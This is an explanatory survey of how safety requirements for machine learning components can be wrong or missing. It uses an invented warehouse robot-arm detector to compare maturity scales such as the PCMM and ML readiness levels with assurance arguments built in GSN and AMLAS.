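# Exposing wrong or incomplete safety requirements for machine learning components

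## What a safety requirement for a learned component is, and how it can be wrong

A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Engineers build such components into systems that can hurt people. For example, a neural network may pick out road signs for an automated car, or a model may recommend drug doses for intensive care patients. A safety requirement for a learned component is a statement of what the component must do, and how reliably, so that the larger system does not cause unacceptable harm. Engineers train the component to meet the requirement, test it against the requirement, and release it if the tests come out well.

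A requirement fault occurs when a safety requirement is wrong, or when nobody wrote one that the system needed. This differs from the more familiar problem of a component failing to meet a correct requirement. Ordinary testing is poor at revealing requirement faults because testers base their pass criteria on the faulty requirements.

Maturity scales and assurance arguments are two alternative ways to judge a component and catch such faults. A maturity scale is a rubric that assigns ordered levels to a model, or to the work behind it, according to the available evidence. For example, a team might earn a higher level by adding field trials to its laboratory tests. An assurance argument is a structured set of claims, reasons and evidence for a property such as safety. The argument and its evidence together form an assurance case, which engineers call a safety case when the property is safety.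 A common view is that writing an argument exposes wrong requirements more reliably than assigning a maturity level.

Both depend on hazard analysis. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm in some circumstances, and hazard analysis is a systematic search for hazards and the ways parts of the system can contribute to them. Requirements come from this search, so a hazard that the analysts miss usually has no requirement covering it.

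### From hazard to trained model

The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, sets out a sequence of steps that other safety-critical industries largely share. As Salay and Czarnecki (2018) describe it in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, engineers first identify hazards, such as following another vehicle too closely, and assess the risk of each. They then write top-level requirements, called safety goals, to mitigate the hazards, and refine these into functional requirements, technical requirements and finally hardware and software requirements. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. A companion standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, for instance when a sensor or an algorithm reaches its performance limits.

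A learned component adds steps at the bottom of the chain of safety requirements. Someone has to restate the requirement as measurable properties of a model and its data, and the result is called an ML safety requirement. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) treats the data produced from this requirement as an encoding of the component's specification, since the examples replace the detailed written rules used in ordinary software.

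An invented warehouse example illustrates the whole chain. A robot arm lifts crates in a loading bay that workers also enter, and a trained model checks camera images for people.

| Step | In the warehouse |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The arm moves while a person is within its reach |
| System safety requirement | The arm stands still before any person comes within reach |
| Component requirement | The detector reports anyone who crosses a line 2 m outside the arm's reach, within 0.2 seconds |
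| ML safety requirement | The model detects at least 99.9% of people at the line, in all the lighting the bay has |
| Dataset and metric | 20,000 labelled images, each of one person at the line; recall, the share of those people whom the model detects |
| Trained model | A neural network that detects 19,990 of the 20,000, a recall of 99.95% |

Each row replaces the row above it with something narrower and easier to check, and each replacement can lose some of the meaning. The survey *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) argues that engineers have to explain why the lower requirement suffices for the higher one, in addition to providing a traceable link between them. It found little work that develops such explanations systematically for learned components.

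### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a component meets its stated requirements. Requirement validation means checking that those requirements are the right ones for safety in the real setting. The warehouse detector passes verification because its recall is 99.95%, above the required 99.9%.

The engineers based the 2 m line on walking speed. They allowed 0.2 seconds for detection and knew that the arm takes another 0.8 seconds to stop, so the arm is still one second after a person crosses the line. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.6 m in that time, which leaves 0.4 m to spare. But the night shift uses push scooters. A worker who crosses the line at 4 metres per second is within the arm's reach after half a second, and the arm keeps moving for another half second. The worker is in danger even though the detector met its requirement. More test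 images would not have exposed the mistake, because a still image of a person at the line does not show how fast people approach it.

Requirements engineers have a compact way of writing down what went wrong. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), a framework for requirements in machine learning systems, takes it from the earlier work of Zave and Jackson:

D, S ⊨ R

Here R is the requirements, what people want to be true in the world. S is the specification, what the machine must do. D is the domain assumptions, the facts about the environment that hold whatever the machine does. ⊨ means that D and S together guarantee R. In the warehouse, S was met but R failed because D included the false assumption that nobody approaches faster than 2 metres per second. *From Failure to Alignment* adds that separating R, S and D matters more for learned systems, whose behaviour depends on often implicit assumptions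 about training data and operating conditions.

### Five kinds of requirement fault

The scooter is one of five kinds of fault, and the same warehouse could suffer from all of them.

- A hazard that nobody identified: the arm stops so abruptly at a false alarm that it throws its crate, and no requirement limits false alarms because nobody thought of flying crates.
- A false assumption about the world or the rest of the system: the line sits at 2 m because the engineers believed that everyone in the bay walks.
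- A loss of meaning when a requirement becomes a metric: "detect people" turns into average recall, and the ten people whom the model misses are the only ten in the grey overalls of the cleaning crew.
- Labels or data that encode a different target: the annotators marked only people who were standing, so training and testing both treat a kneeling worker as background.
- A threshold set at the wrong level: 99.9% sounds strict, but in a bay with 500 entries a day it permits one missed person every two days on average.

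In the formula, an unidentified hazard is a gap in R, and a false assumption is an error in D. Lost meaning and a badly set threshold both leave S too weak to ensure R, even when every assumption holds. Mismatched labels fit the formula less neatly, because S may be correct as written while the engineers train and test for something else.

A safety standard can define "hazard" so narrowly that analysts miss some hazards. ISO 26262 ties a hazard to "malfunctioning behaviour". *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road because the steering assistance seems more capable than it is. The steering assistance may be working as designed, so an analyst who kept strictly to the definition could leave that hazard off the list. The paper recommends widening the definition.

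An assumption behind a requirement can be true at first and become false later, as when a warehouse buys scooters a year after the engineers write the requirement. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026), which concerns the car industry, uses "requirements debt" to mean the incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or outdated requirements that build up in a project. Teams that build perception components repeatedly collect new data and retrain, and the assumptions behind the original requirements can shift as they do so. The paper notes that there is still little empirical evidence on how this happens.

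*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), which describes a method for building safety cases for learned components, gives an example of how a requirement can lose meaning. The need to identify a pedestrian becomes a rule about bounding boxes, the rectangles that a detector draws around objects. Every box that the model produces may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. This rule is measurable and relevant to a car that has to steer around someone, but a detector that drew no boxes would satisfy it. Other requirements have to cover missed pedestrians, and somebody has to notice that they are needed. Familiar metrics such as recall do not remove this difficulty. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite work by Berry which showed that high recall does not directly imply safe operation, nor low recall unsafe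 operation, because much depends on the circumstances in which the misses occur.

Labels can differ from their intended meaning partly because people apply the same concept inconsistently. In an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues, reported by Shahbeigi and Hawkins, people labelled a set of web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time. The figure should not be applied to road images, but it shows that even one careful annotator is not a fixed standard. General requirements on data, such as coverage or completeness, do not settle questions like whether a kneeling worker counts as a person. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) argues for treating instructions to annotators as a distinct type of requirement, with a card for negotiating what the labels should mean and a template that ties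 them to scenarios.

All five differ from a model's failure to meet a correct requirement. If the line were in the right place, the labels were right and the network reached a recall of only 97%, the component would be at fault. Verification would detect the shortfall and the team would retrain the network. A rough test is whether the system would still be unsafe if the component perfectly met every requirement, both as written and as encoded in the data. If it would, the requirements are at fault.

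It is not always clear whether the requirement or the model is at fault. Suppose the requirement covers everyone in the bay, but the photographers took all the images in summer, and in January the model misses people in hooded coats. The model has failed the written requirement, which was correct. But the engineers trained and tested towards the dataset, and if that counts as the requirement, hooded coats were never part of it. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, treats the dataset as part of the specification and holds it to the same standards of correctness and completeness as any written item. On this view the missing coats are a requirement fault, which seems the more useful classification because no amount of testing on the existing images would have found the problem.

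### Examples in place of a specification

People wrote wrong requirements long before machine learning. The AMLAS guidance compares writing ML safety requirements to writing them for avionics and infusion pumps. But with a learned component, the part of the specification where a reviewer might have spotted the mistake often does not exist.

Perception is the standard example. Delseny and colleagues try to specify a pedestrian detector using dictionary definitions. Merriam-Webster defines a pedestrian as "a person going on foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" fixes the omission, but "person" is vague, and looking it up leads to "human", which is no clearer. Each definition relies on another word, and none reaches anything that a camera measures. Delseny and colleagues concede that every non-mathematical definition has this weakness. The problem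 is worse for learned components because engineers use them exactly where the concept is far from the available data, here an array of pixels.

So engineers supply examples instead, and Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set is no adequate substitute for a specification. In their account, ISO 26262 assumes that engineers specify each component's safety requirements completely and can check every refinement against the level above, so that a safety case can trace the finished software back to the hazards. A specification can support this because it covers a whole class of inputs, possibly an infinite one, whereas a training set is necessarily incomplete and covers only its own members. Nothing guarantees that those members represent the inputs the component will meet, and they may include very few dangerous cases because such cases are often rare. Training fits the model to the examples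 as closely as the model and the learning algorithm allow, so a good fit is not an independent check on anything the examples left out.

Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much of the standard's toolbox a missing specification puts out of action. They took the verification and testing methods that ISO 26262 recommends for software, gave each a weight of 1 if the standard recommends it and 2 if it highly recommends it, and added up the weights of the methods that would still apply:

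S(a) = Σ C(m)·R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

R(m, a) is the weight of method m at risk level a, and C(m) is 1 if the method remains usable and 0 otherwise. The scores below are averages over the standard's four risk levels.

| Condition | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the model | 0.26 | 0.97 |

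About half of the catalogued methods cannot be used without a specification. When nobody can read a neural network, three quarters of the verification methods, such as inspections and walkthroughs, cannot be used either, though testing is hardly affected. These fractions rest on the scorers' own judgement of which methods apply, and they count methods rather than the faults those methods would have caught. The loss still matters for requirement faults in particular, because a walkthrough lets an engineer compare a design with its stated purpose and object to either.

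Salay and colleagues, from the same research group, had offered a reply a year earlier, observing that a learned component has several levels of specification, some of which can meet the standard's assumption. A high-level requirement such as "identify pedestrians" is abstract, but engineers can state it and trace it to the hazard of hitting someone. They can write detailed requirements for the training, validation and test data and check the collected data against them, using measures of coverage as a proxy for completeness. They can also write partial specifications, such as that no pedestrian is taller than 9 feet, which lets a filter discard any taller detection.

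The reply is right that much can still be checked, but this helps more with verification than with validation. "Identify pedestrians" seems complete until someone asks who counts as a pedestrian, and it still doesn't say whether wheelchair users are included. Checking images against a data requirement confirms that the team collected what it planned to collect, but not that it planned to collect the right things. Even the 9-foot rule is a claim about the world that someone has to validate, and a performer on stilts would be a counterexample. But a reviewer can read that rule and dispute it, whereas an omission among 20,000 images isn't written down anywhere.

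Later work has tried to recover some of that visibility. *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* (Rahimi, 2019) proposed building an explicit, widely accepted benchmark for a hard-to-specify concept such as "pedestrian" and comparing the dataset with it to reveal which varieties are missing. The comparison needs a reference outside the dataset, and Shahbeigi and Hawkins found only one framework in the literature, by Barzamini and Rahimi, that supplied such a reference.

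A more mathematical approach puts bounds on the component's errors instead of defining the concept. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes "perception contracts", which over-approximate what a perception module may output across some part of its environment. If the outputs stay inside those bounds, researchers can prove a property of the whole system, for example that a car never leaves its lane. They have built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing. But the real module is too complex to prove that it always satisfies the contract, so they check this on samples of inputs and outputs. This again raises the question of whether the samples represent the world.

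The gap was still open in October 2026. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists a "specification bottleneck" as its first research challenge. It notes that safety requirements for such systems are scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and unstated human expectations. It proposes having large general-purpose models draft candidate requirements, then using formal consistency checks, empirical evidence and human review to confirm or reject them.

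### Intended and specified behaviour

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes the problem more generally as a semantic gap between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. It traces this gap to three causes. The environment is complex and keeps changing, so nobody can describe it fully at design time. The system is also complex and hard to predict. Finally, designers are handing the system decisions that people used to make with interpretation and ethical judgement, much of which nobody ever had to write down.

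Burton and colleagues argue that machine learning shifts the difficulty of specifying intended behaviour without removing it. A model can learn from examples what nobody managed to specify. But instead of deriving a specification, engineers now have to demonstrate that the learned behaviour matches the intended behaviour, without a complete statement of what was intended.

In practice, designers narrow the gap by limiting the task. For an automated car, they define an operational design domain, which states the conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which the car is meant to work. They have far fewer situations to specify for a motorway pilot that runs only on certain stretches in good weather and never overtakes. This makes the car less useful, and the stated conditions are another requirement that can be wrong.

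Burton and colleagues' medical example is the AI Clinician, a research system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It uses 48 variables from the electronic patient record to place each patient in one of 750 states. For each four-hour window, it recommends one of five dose levels for intravenous fluid and one of five for vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The intention is to treat and cure the patient, but the specification is to choose actions with a high predicted probability of moving the patient towards higher-scoring states. A doctor also draws on the patient's history and a physical examination, which the system does not use. Burton and colleagues describe how the system might recommend more fluid when a clinician at the bedside could tell that the patient already had too much.

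Testing the AI Clinician by following its advice could injure patients, so its developers compared its recommendations with records of what doctors had done. To make the comparison possible, they modelled the doctors, like the AI Clinician, as deciding only from the patient's current recorded state. The specification and the test therefore both ignore the patient's earlier states, so a good test result is weak evidence that ignoring them is safe.

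## What maturity scales ask about requirements

A maturity scale lists the attributes that its designers think make a model trustworthy and describes the evidence needed to reach each level of each attribute. Assessors compare a project's evidence with these descriptions, so whether they can catch a requirement fault depends largely on which attributes the scale includes. Some scales have no attribute for requirements. On others, assessors check that the team has written its requirements down, and on a few they also have some way to check that the requirements are right.

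### The Predictive Capability Maturity Model

The Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM) comes from Sandia National Laboratories, which uses computer simulations in its work on nuclear weapons. Simulations let engineers estimate how a system will behave in conditions they cannot test, so engineers need to know how far to trust the results. *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano, 2007) presents the scale, which is designed for programs that solve the equations of physics numerically rather than for learned components. Later scales for machine learning work in much the same way, and the paper is explicit about what a score leaves out.

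They designed their scale so that assessors examine six elements. They rejected colleagues' claim that a simulation with more detailed physics must predict better. Some colleagues also held that anything a sufficiently good scientist produced was trustworthy, which they thought unworkable as a standard for large projects.

| Element | What assessors examine |
|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | How much detail of the system's shape the simulation includes |
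| Physics and material model fidelity | Whether the equations rest on physics or on fitting to data, and how far the simulation extrapolates beyond that data |
| Code verification | Whether the software solves its equations correctly |
| Solution verification | Numerical errors, and human mistakes in setting up a run |
| Model validation | How closely the results match experiments, and how relevant those experiments are to the application |
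| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis | Which uncertainties affect the results, and by how much |

Each element gets a level from 0 to 3. At level 0, the team has assessed little or nothing and relies on personal judgement. At level 1, it has made some informal assessments, with some internal review. Level 2 requires some formal assessment and some external review. At level 3, independent outside reviewers have made essentially all the assessments.

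"Model validation" in this table means testing the simulation by comparing its predictions with experiments. Requirement validation would test whether the engineers are predicting the right quantity under the right conditions.

Not every simulation needs level 3. Sandia National Laboratories describes how a team can set target levels for the intended application and compare them with the levels it has achieved, which helps it decide where to spend effort. *Development of a Fourth Generation Predictive Capability Maturity Model* (Hills, Witkowski and colleagues, 2013) recounts that earlier versions of the scale tied each level to a typical use. Level 0 suited early scoping studies, where little depended on the simulation, while level 3 suited decisions with serious consequences that rested on the simulation, such as certifying a component.

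The intended use therefore determines how much evidence a team needs, but none of the six elements prompts an assessor to question how that use is described. Oberkampf and colleagues also state that the scale does not assess whether a simulation's accuracy, or the engineered system's performance, meets the application's requirements. Suppose outside experts rigorously establish that a simulation's temperature predictions can be wrong by 40 degrees. The simulation could reach level 3 on every element and still be useless to a designer who needs predictions within 10 degrees. A PCMM score thus measures how thoroughly people have examined the simulation, and provides neither verification against the application's requirements nor validation of those requirements.

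### Ranking phenomena before scoring

Sandia's engineers question what a simulation has to represent in a separate exercise before they score anything. The exercise produces a phenomena identification and ranking table (PIRT). *Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)* (Mullins, Beghini and colleagues, 2018), a set of slides for running assessment meetings, explains how to make one. Analysts list the physical phenomena that matter for the application and rank how important each is for a specific quantity they want to predict. Then they judge, for each phenomenon, whether the mathematical model, the code, the validation evidence and the model's parameters are adequate for the intended use. A phenomenon that ranks high in importance and low in adequacy is a gap for the team to deal with.

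The engineers in the hypothetical warehouse could have done the same. The quantity that matters there is how far a person is from the arm's reach when the arm stops.

| Phenomenon | Importance for that distance | How well the design and tests cover it |
|---|---|---|
| How fast people approach | High | Low: the engineers assumed walking speed |
| How long the arm takes to stop | High | Medium: they timed it with only one size of crate |
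| Lighting | Medium | High: the images cover all the lighting in the bay |
| Colour of clothing | Medium | Low: few images show grey overalls |

The first row would have given somebody a reason to find out how fast people move in the bay, and they would probably have discovered the scooters. The table helps because analysts start from a quantity in the world and work back to what the design must handle.

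A ranking table helps only if analysts choose the right quantity. If a robot arm stops abruptly and throws a crate it is carrying, the distance between the arm and the nearest person may still be safe, so a table for that distance would have no row for thrown crates. Analysts can also rank only the phenomena they think of. A ranking table is therefore better at exposing false assumptions about a known hazard than at revealing an unidentified one.

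In 2013 Hills and colleagues tried a revised PCMM on four Sandia projects, including one on the aerodynamics of a bomb carried by an aircraft. The teams reported that a ranking table was essential, but some projects had none, and some people did not seem to know what one was. Hills and colleagues then made the table a condition for starting an assessment, along with a defined application, customer and set of customer requirements.

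### Scoring the customer's requirements

In the 2013 trials, many customers, meaning the people who would use the simulation results, did not feel that the assessment needed them. Some were reluctant to name a target level and preferred to leave it to the simulation experts, although the target was supposed to follow from how the customer would use the results.

Hills and colleagues responded by adding an element that scores the completeness of the customer's specification. Assessors rate how well the team has defined the customer's needs and the conditions in which it will use the simulation, as well as the ranking table and the review of the specification. To reach level 3, a team must have defined all the needs and obtained the customer's formal confirmation that the planned product addresses them. The ranking table must also cover all the major phenomena and the significant secondary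 ones, and outside reviewers must have certified the specification.

Assessors who use this element check that requirements exist and that the customer agrees with them. Agreement is a form of requirement validation, and it is useful when the customer knows the setting better than the engineers do. If the warehouse team had asked the night shift to confirm that everyone in the bay walks, someone would probably have objected, but the day manager might have signed the same statement. Level 3 requires "all" needs and "all" major phenomena, but assessors have no complete list to compare with the team's, so a team that has never heard of the scooters can sincerely claim level 3.

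Hills and colleagues wrote that only further experience would show whether the new element worked. The later slides by Mullins and colleagues omit it and list six elements much like those of 2007. They present application requirements as background to the assessment. The meeting template begins with good questions about requirements, such as how decision makers will use the results and which quantities they need, but nobody scores the answers.

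The slides also describe the PCMM as a tool for planning and communication, not "a mechanism for criticizing and poking holes in analysis credibility". Hills and colleagues had already dropped the word "maturity" from the level headings because users disliked the implied grading. A friendly assessment may get more honest evidence from a team. But finding a wrong requirement usually involves telling someone that they have misunderstood the job, and people who have been told not to criticize may keep quiet.

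### Gated reviews for machine learning

NASA's Technology Readiness Levels rate a technology's maturity on nine levels, from an observed basic principle to a system proven in operation. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapts them into ten levels (0 to 9), from theoretical research to the monitoring of a deployed system. A project has to pass a review to move up. A system with several parts takes the level of its least ready part, so an untested camera link keeps the whole system at a low level even if the detector is well tested.

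The research team first writes requirements at level 2, in a formal document with steps for verification and validation. Lavin and colleagues explain validation as asking whether the team is building the right product, which is close to requirement validation. Product managers and others outside the research group often first see the project at level 4. At level 5 the team drafts product requirements, and reviewers check that the stakeholders agree on them. At level 8 a panel representing all the stakeholders reviews every technical and product requirement and the evidence for each.

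The requirements have to exist, and several groups with different knowledge can object to them. Lavin and colleagues describe a project in which this helped. A model for spotting abnormal tissue in images of brain samples began as geometry research with no application in mind. Reviews at levels 3 to 5 found that users had to be able to interpret the output, the system had to report its confidence, and a human expert had to stay involved. Checks on data management raised the concern that users might skew the model's data by giving it mainly the cases they found difficult. Domain experts also helped the team see that the usual balance between false alarms and misses was wrong for some unusual cases.

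The reviewers in this account found missing requirements and a badly chosen trade-off before release. This is encouraging, but the account comes from the framework's own developers, one of whom also helped create the tissue model, and they had no similar project without reviews to compare it with. They also credit the reviewers' discussions for these findings. An outsider who learned only that the model had reached level 5 would not know that the requirements had changed, or why.

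### A quality score at Booking.com

Castelli, Chouliaras and Goldenberg (2025), in *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality*, describe a scale that they introduced at the travel company Booking.com, which runs hundreds of machine learning systems. Assessors check 25 attributes, such as accuracy, monitoring, readable code and fairness. For each one they record no gap (0), a small gap (1) or a large gap (2), and they combine the gaps into a quality score between 0 and 100:

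Q = 100 × (1 − Σg / 2N)

Here Σg is the sum of the gaps and N is the number of attributes. Each of the five maturity levels also has a list of attributes that a system must satisfy. An experimental system needs only level 1, while a business-critical system, such as one that brings in more than 1% of yearly revenue, needs level 5. As with the PCMM, the target level depends on the intended use, but here the stakes are mostly commercial.

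Suppose the warehouse detector has one small gap, so it scores 100 × (1 − 1/50) = 98. None of the 25 attributes concerns where the line should be, so the team could move the line to a safer place, retest the detector and still get 98. For accuracy, the model must beat a simple baseline and the team must validate the input data. For responsiveness, the system must meet its speed requirement, whatever that is.

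One attribute, effectiveness, does depend on what happens when the system is used. From level 3 upwards, a team has to verify it in an A/B experiment, which compares results for users who get the system with results for users who get an alternative. This tests the system against its purpose, whereas an ordinary accuracy test checks it only against its specification. Booking.com ran such experiments on old systems that had no clear owner. It cleaned up dozens that people had believed were useful, and some of the experiments showed that a simple substitute improved business results.

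Such an experiment would almost certainly expose a wrong requirement that lost the company bookings, but it could miss a wrong safety requirement. If a scooter meets the moving arm once in 100,000 entries, this will happen about once every 200 days in a bay with 500 entries a day, so the experiment would mean waiting for someone to get hurt. Castelli and colleagues recommend their levels for large organisations without safety-critical applications, and suggest that others might want stricter ones.

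### A cap for poor specifications

Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, merged three earlier frameworks, including that of Lavin and colleagues, into a nine-level scale with an explicit item for specification. The level depends first on where the evidence comes from. Experiments on toy data earn a low level, a pilot in the real setting earns level 7, and long-term operation with monitoring earns level 9. Deficiencies in six areas can then cap the level. One area is the specification of the use case and its criteria for success. The others are access to data, data quality, the legality of using the data, expert knowledge and the choice and tuning of the algorithm. The rule for combining them is:

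L = min(e, c₁, …, c₆, r)

Here e is the level that the evidence supports. Each c is 4 or 6 if its area has a deficiency and 9 if it has none. The last term, r, is 7 for an uncertified system in a regulated field and 9 otherwise. A project with a successful pilot has e = 7, but if its specification has a cap of 4, the project gets level 4.

The assessors, which are language models, may apply a cap only when the project's description explicitly reveals a deficiency, and they treat omissions as neutral. Vasquez and colleagues wanted a strict rule because a single model given the whole assessment tended to invent gaps that the text did not support. Under this rule, assessors can penalise a specification that its writers describe as incomplete, but they have no way to recognise one that is complete and wrong. For example, a team that admits it has not settled how fast people approach the arm may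 get a cap, while a team that wrongly writes "2 metres per second" or never mentions speed gets none.

Vasquez and colleagues tried the scale on ten graduate theses. The clearest example of a cap was a thesis on detecting tomatoes whose author acknowledged that the validation images were unevenly spread across the classes. A single model doing the whole assessment had missed this passage, but the model responsible for data quality found it, and the level fell from 5 to 4. This suggests that splitting up the work helps assessors find admitted weaknesses. The trial had no expert ratings for comparison, so it could not establish whether the levels were correct.

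Other recent scales give the problem statement more weight. Vasquez and colleagues mention one by Müller and colleagues in which a team must frame the problem in terms of its field of use before starting technical implementation. Vasquez and colleagues also report that Browne and colleagues, working on national security, found systems at the top of NASA's scale that could fall to the lowest level once assessors considered risks specific to AI. A system's rating can depend more on which attributes the scale's designers chose than on the system itself.

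### Automotive SPICE

Car manufacturers use Automotive SPICE to assess how well their suppliers develop software. Version 4.0 added processes for machine learning, including one for analysing machine learning requirements. Engineers derive these requirements, including those on data, from the software requirements. They analyse them for correctness and testability, keep them traceable to the software requirements and agree them with the people affected. Assessors rate such outcomes as "not", "partially", "largely" or "fully" achieved, and the ratings determine a capability level from 0 to 5.

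Correctness is on the list, so Automotive SPICE assessors look for more than the existence of a document, but they rate the process. In the warehouse, an assessor would look for evidence that engineers had analysed the 2 m line, and would find a calculation based on walking speed. The assessor would not normally go to the bay at night to check whether people walk. Traceability does not help much either, because engineers can copy the false assumption from the software requirement into the machine learning requirement, and the two will be consistent.

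### The argument that scores are blind to wrong requirements

People who prefer assurance arguments often claim that a score cannot reveal a wrong requirement. Their reasoning has two premises:

1. A score depends only on a project's evidence, judged against stated attributes.
2. Those attributes take the stated use of the component as given.

If a maturity score depends only on the evidence and the component's stated use, correcting a wrong requirement need not change the score. When the stated use differs from the real use, a team can collect excellent evidence for the wrong use and get an excellent score.

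Suppose assessors rate the warehouse detector from 0 to 3 on four attributes modelled on the PCMM. The team then finds out about the scooters. A scooter covers 4 m before the arm stops, so the team moves the line from 2 m to 4.5 m outside the arm's reach. At first the team has only the old test images, which show people at the old line. Later it collects new images and repeats the tests.

| | Line at 2 m | Line at 4.5 m, old images | Line at 4.5 m, new images |
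|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the test images to the stated use | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Rigour of the accuracy tests | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Uncertainty in the measured recall | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Checks on the software | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Does the requirement protect people on scooters? | No | Yes | Yes |

As the argument predicts, the first and last columns have the same scores, although the requirement in the first endangers people and the requirement in the last does not. The middle column is a bigger problem for the scale, because the average halves when the requirement improves. The drop is reasonable, since the team knows less about how the detector performs at the new line. But a manager who watches only the average will think the project has gone backwards, and a team under pressure to raise its score has a reason not to look for mistakes in its requirements.

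Oberkampf and colleagues advised against combining scores, and proposed that anyone who must combine them always report the minimum and maximum with the average. That would not help here, because the minimum is 2 and the maximum is 3 both before the correction and after the new tests.

### Where the argument fails

The second premise is true of the original PCMM and of most attributes at Booking.com, but not of every scale. Some scales have an item about the requirement itself, and the next table applies those items to the 2 m line.

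| Scale | Relevant item | How the 2 m line could still pass | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth-generation PCMM | The customer's specification and the ranking table | The customer also assumes that everyone walks | Feedback from the night shift, or a row for approach speed |
| Readiness levels for machine learning | Stakeholder reviews of the requirements | No reviewer knows how the night shift works | A reviewer who does |
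| Booking.com's framework | A/B experiment | Injuries are too rare to show up | A long trial that counts near misses |
| Unified nine-level scale | Cap for a deficient specification | The project's description admits no gap | A pilot that runs at night |
| Automotive SPICE | Analysis of the requirements for correctness | The analysis uses walking speed | An analyst who measures real speeds |

The wrong line can pass on every one of these scales if everyone involved shares the false assumption, but it can also fail on all of them if somebody brings in a fact from the warehouse. For example, an outside reviewer who knew about the scooters could refuse to certify the specification on the fourth-generation PCMM, and the level would go up only after the team fixed it. A score can therefore reveal a wrong requirement, but teams earn most of the points on these scales with documents, traceability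 and agreement, and a wrong requirement can have all three.

Evidence from operation weakens the argument in a different way, because a pilot exposes the component to its real use instead of the stated one. The unified scale requires a working prototype in the real setting for level 7. Lavin and colleagues recommend a period in "shadow mode" before release, in which the model runs on live data without controlling anything. A night-time pilot in the warehouse would include scooters even if no one had thought of them. But if the team logs only whether the detector reports each person within 0.2 seconds of crossing the line, every scooter rider will count as a success. The pilot exposes the fault only if someone also measures how close the riders come to the moving arm.

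Defenders of scales can also point out that the argument concerns the score, not the work of producing it. Oberkampf and colleagues count the discussions that an assessment provokes, which would not have happened otherwise, among its most significant results. The teams in the 2013 trials reported better communication with each other and with their customers. If a shift supervisor mentions scooters in such a discussion, the assessment has exposed the fault, even if no score changes.

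This reply is good, but it makes discovery depend on who attends and what they happen to mention. Assurance arguments have the same weakness, because a team can build a convincing argument on a false assumption, and the AMLAS method takes the system's safety requirements as an input. Only comparative studies could establish which kind of work uncovers such facts more often.

Unlike a written argument, a maturity score doesn't record the assumptions behind it. An average of 2.5 doesn't show that anyone assumed everyone walks, so nobody reading it a year later can object to that assumption. Some designers of scales have tried to deal with this. Mullins and colleagues insist that assessors discuss the supporting evidence along with the levels. Projects that follow Lavin and colleagues keep a card with a space for key assumptions, and the tissue model's card lists the assumption that the training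 images and the images in use come from exactly the same sensors. If the warehouse detector had a card with the entry "everyone in the bay walks", the person ordering the first scooter might notice the problem, whatever level the detector had reached.

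## What an assurance argument claims about requirements

In an assurance argument, engineers can write an assumption such as "everyone in the bay walks" next to the claims that depend on it. They also have to either argue that the requirements are the right ones or assume that somebody else has established this. Which of the two they do largely determines whether the argument exposes a wrong requirement.

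### How engineers draw an argument

Engineers in many industries use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language for assurance arguments. The goal at the top of the diagram is a claim they want the reader to accept, such as "the arm is safe to operate in the loading bay". They break this goal into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly.

| Element | What it holds |
|---|---|
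| Goal | A claim |
| Strategy | The way in which smaller goals support a larger one |
| Solution | A reference to evidence, such as a test report |
| Context | Information that a claim relies on, such as a description of the bay |
| Assumption | A statement that the argument takes as true without supporting it |
| Justification | The reason for a choice, such as why a strategy is suitable |

One type of arrow connects a goal to whatever supports it, and another connects it to its contexts, assumptions and justifications. A diamond marks a goal that still lacks support. A black square marks a point where readers need a separate argument for confidence, such as an argument that the description of the bay is complete.

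Engineers often start from a pattern, a ready-made argument with placeholders in curly brackets for the details of their system. A pattern saves work and includes claims that its users might otherwise forget. But Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous, since it holds only where its contexts and assumptions do.

### Two stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring machine learning components, provides a GSN pattern for each of its six stages. Engineers define the scope of the argument, derive the ML safety requirements, prepare the data, train the model, verify it and deploy it. The first two stages deal with requirements. After a failed test, engineers may return to the data or the requirements.

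In the first stage, engineers use descriptions of the system, its environment and the learned component's role to work out which part of the system's safety requirements the component must meet. In the warehouse, the detector must report within 0.2 seconds anyone who crosses the 2 m line. This allocated requirement does not mention recall or neural networks, because it would apply equally to a light barrier.

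*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* tells engineers to consider the rest of the system when they allocate requirements. A second, conventional sensor could reduce what the detector has to achieve. A human supervisor could too, but people tend to rely too heavily on automated outputs. In cancer screening, the requirement depends on how closely an independent clinician checks each result.

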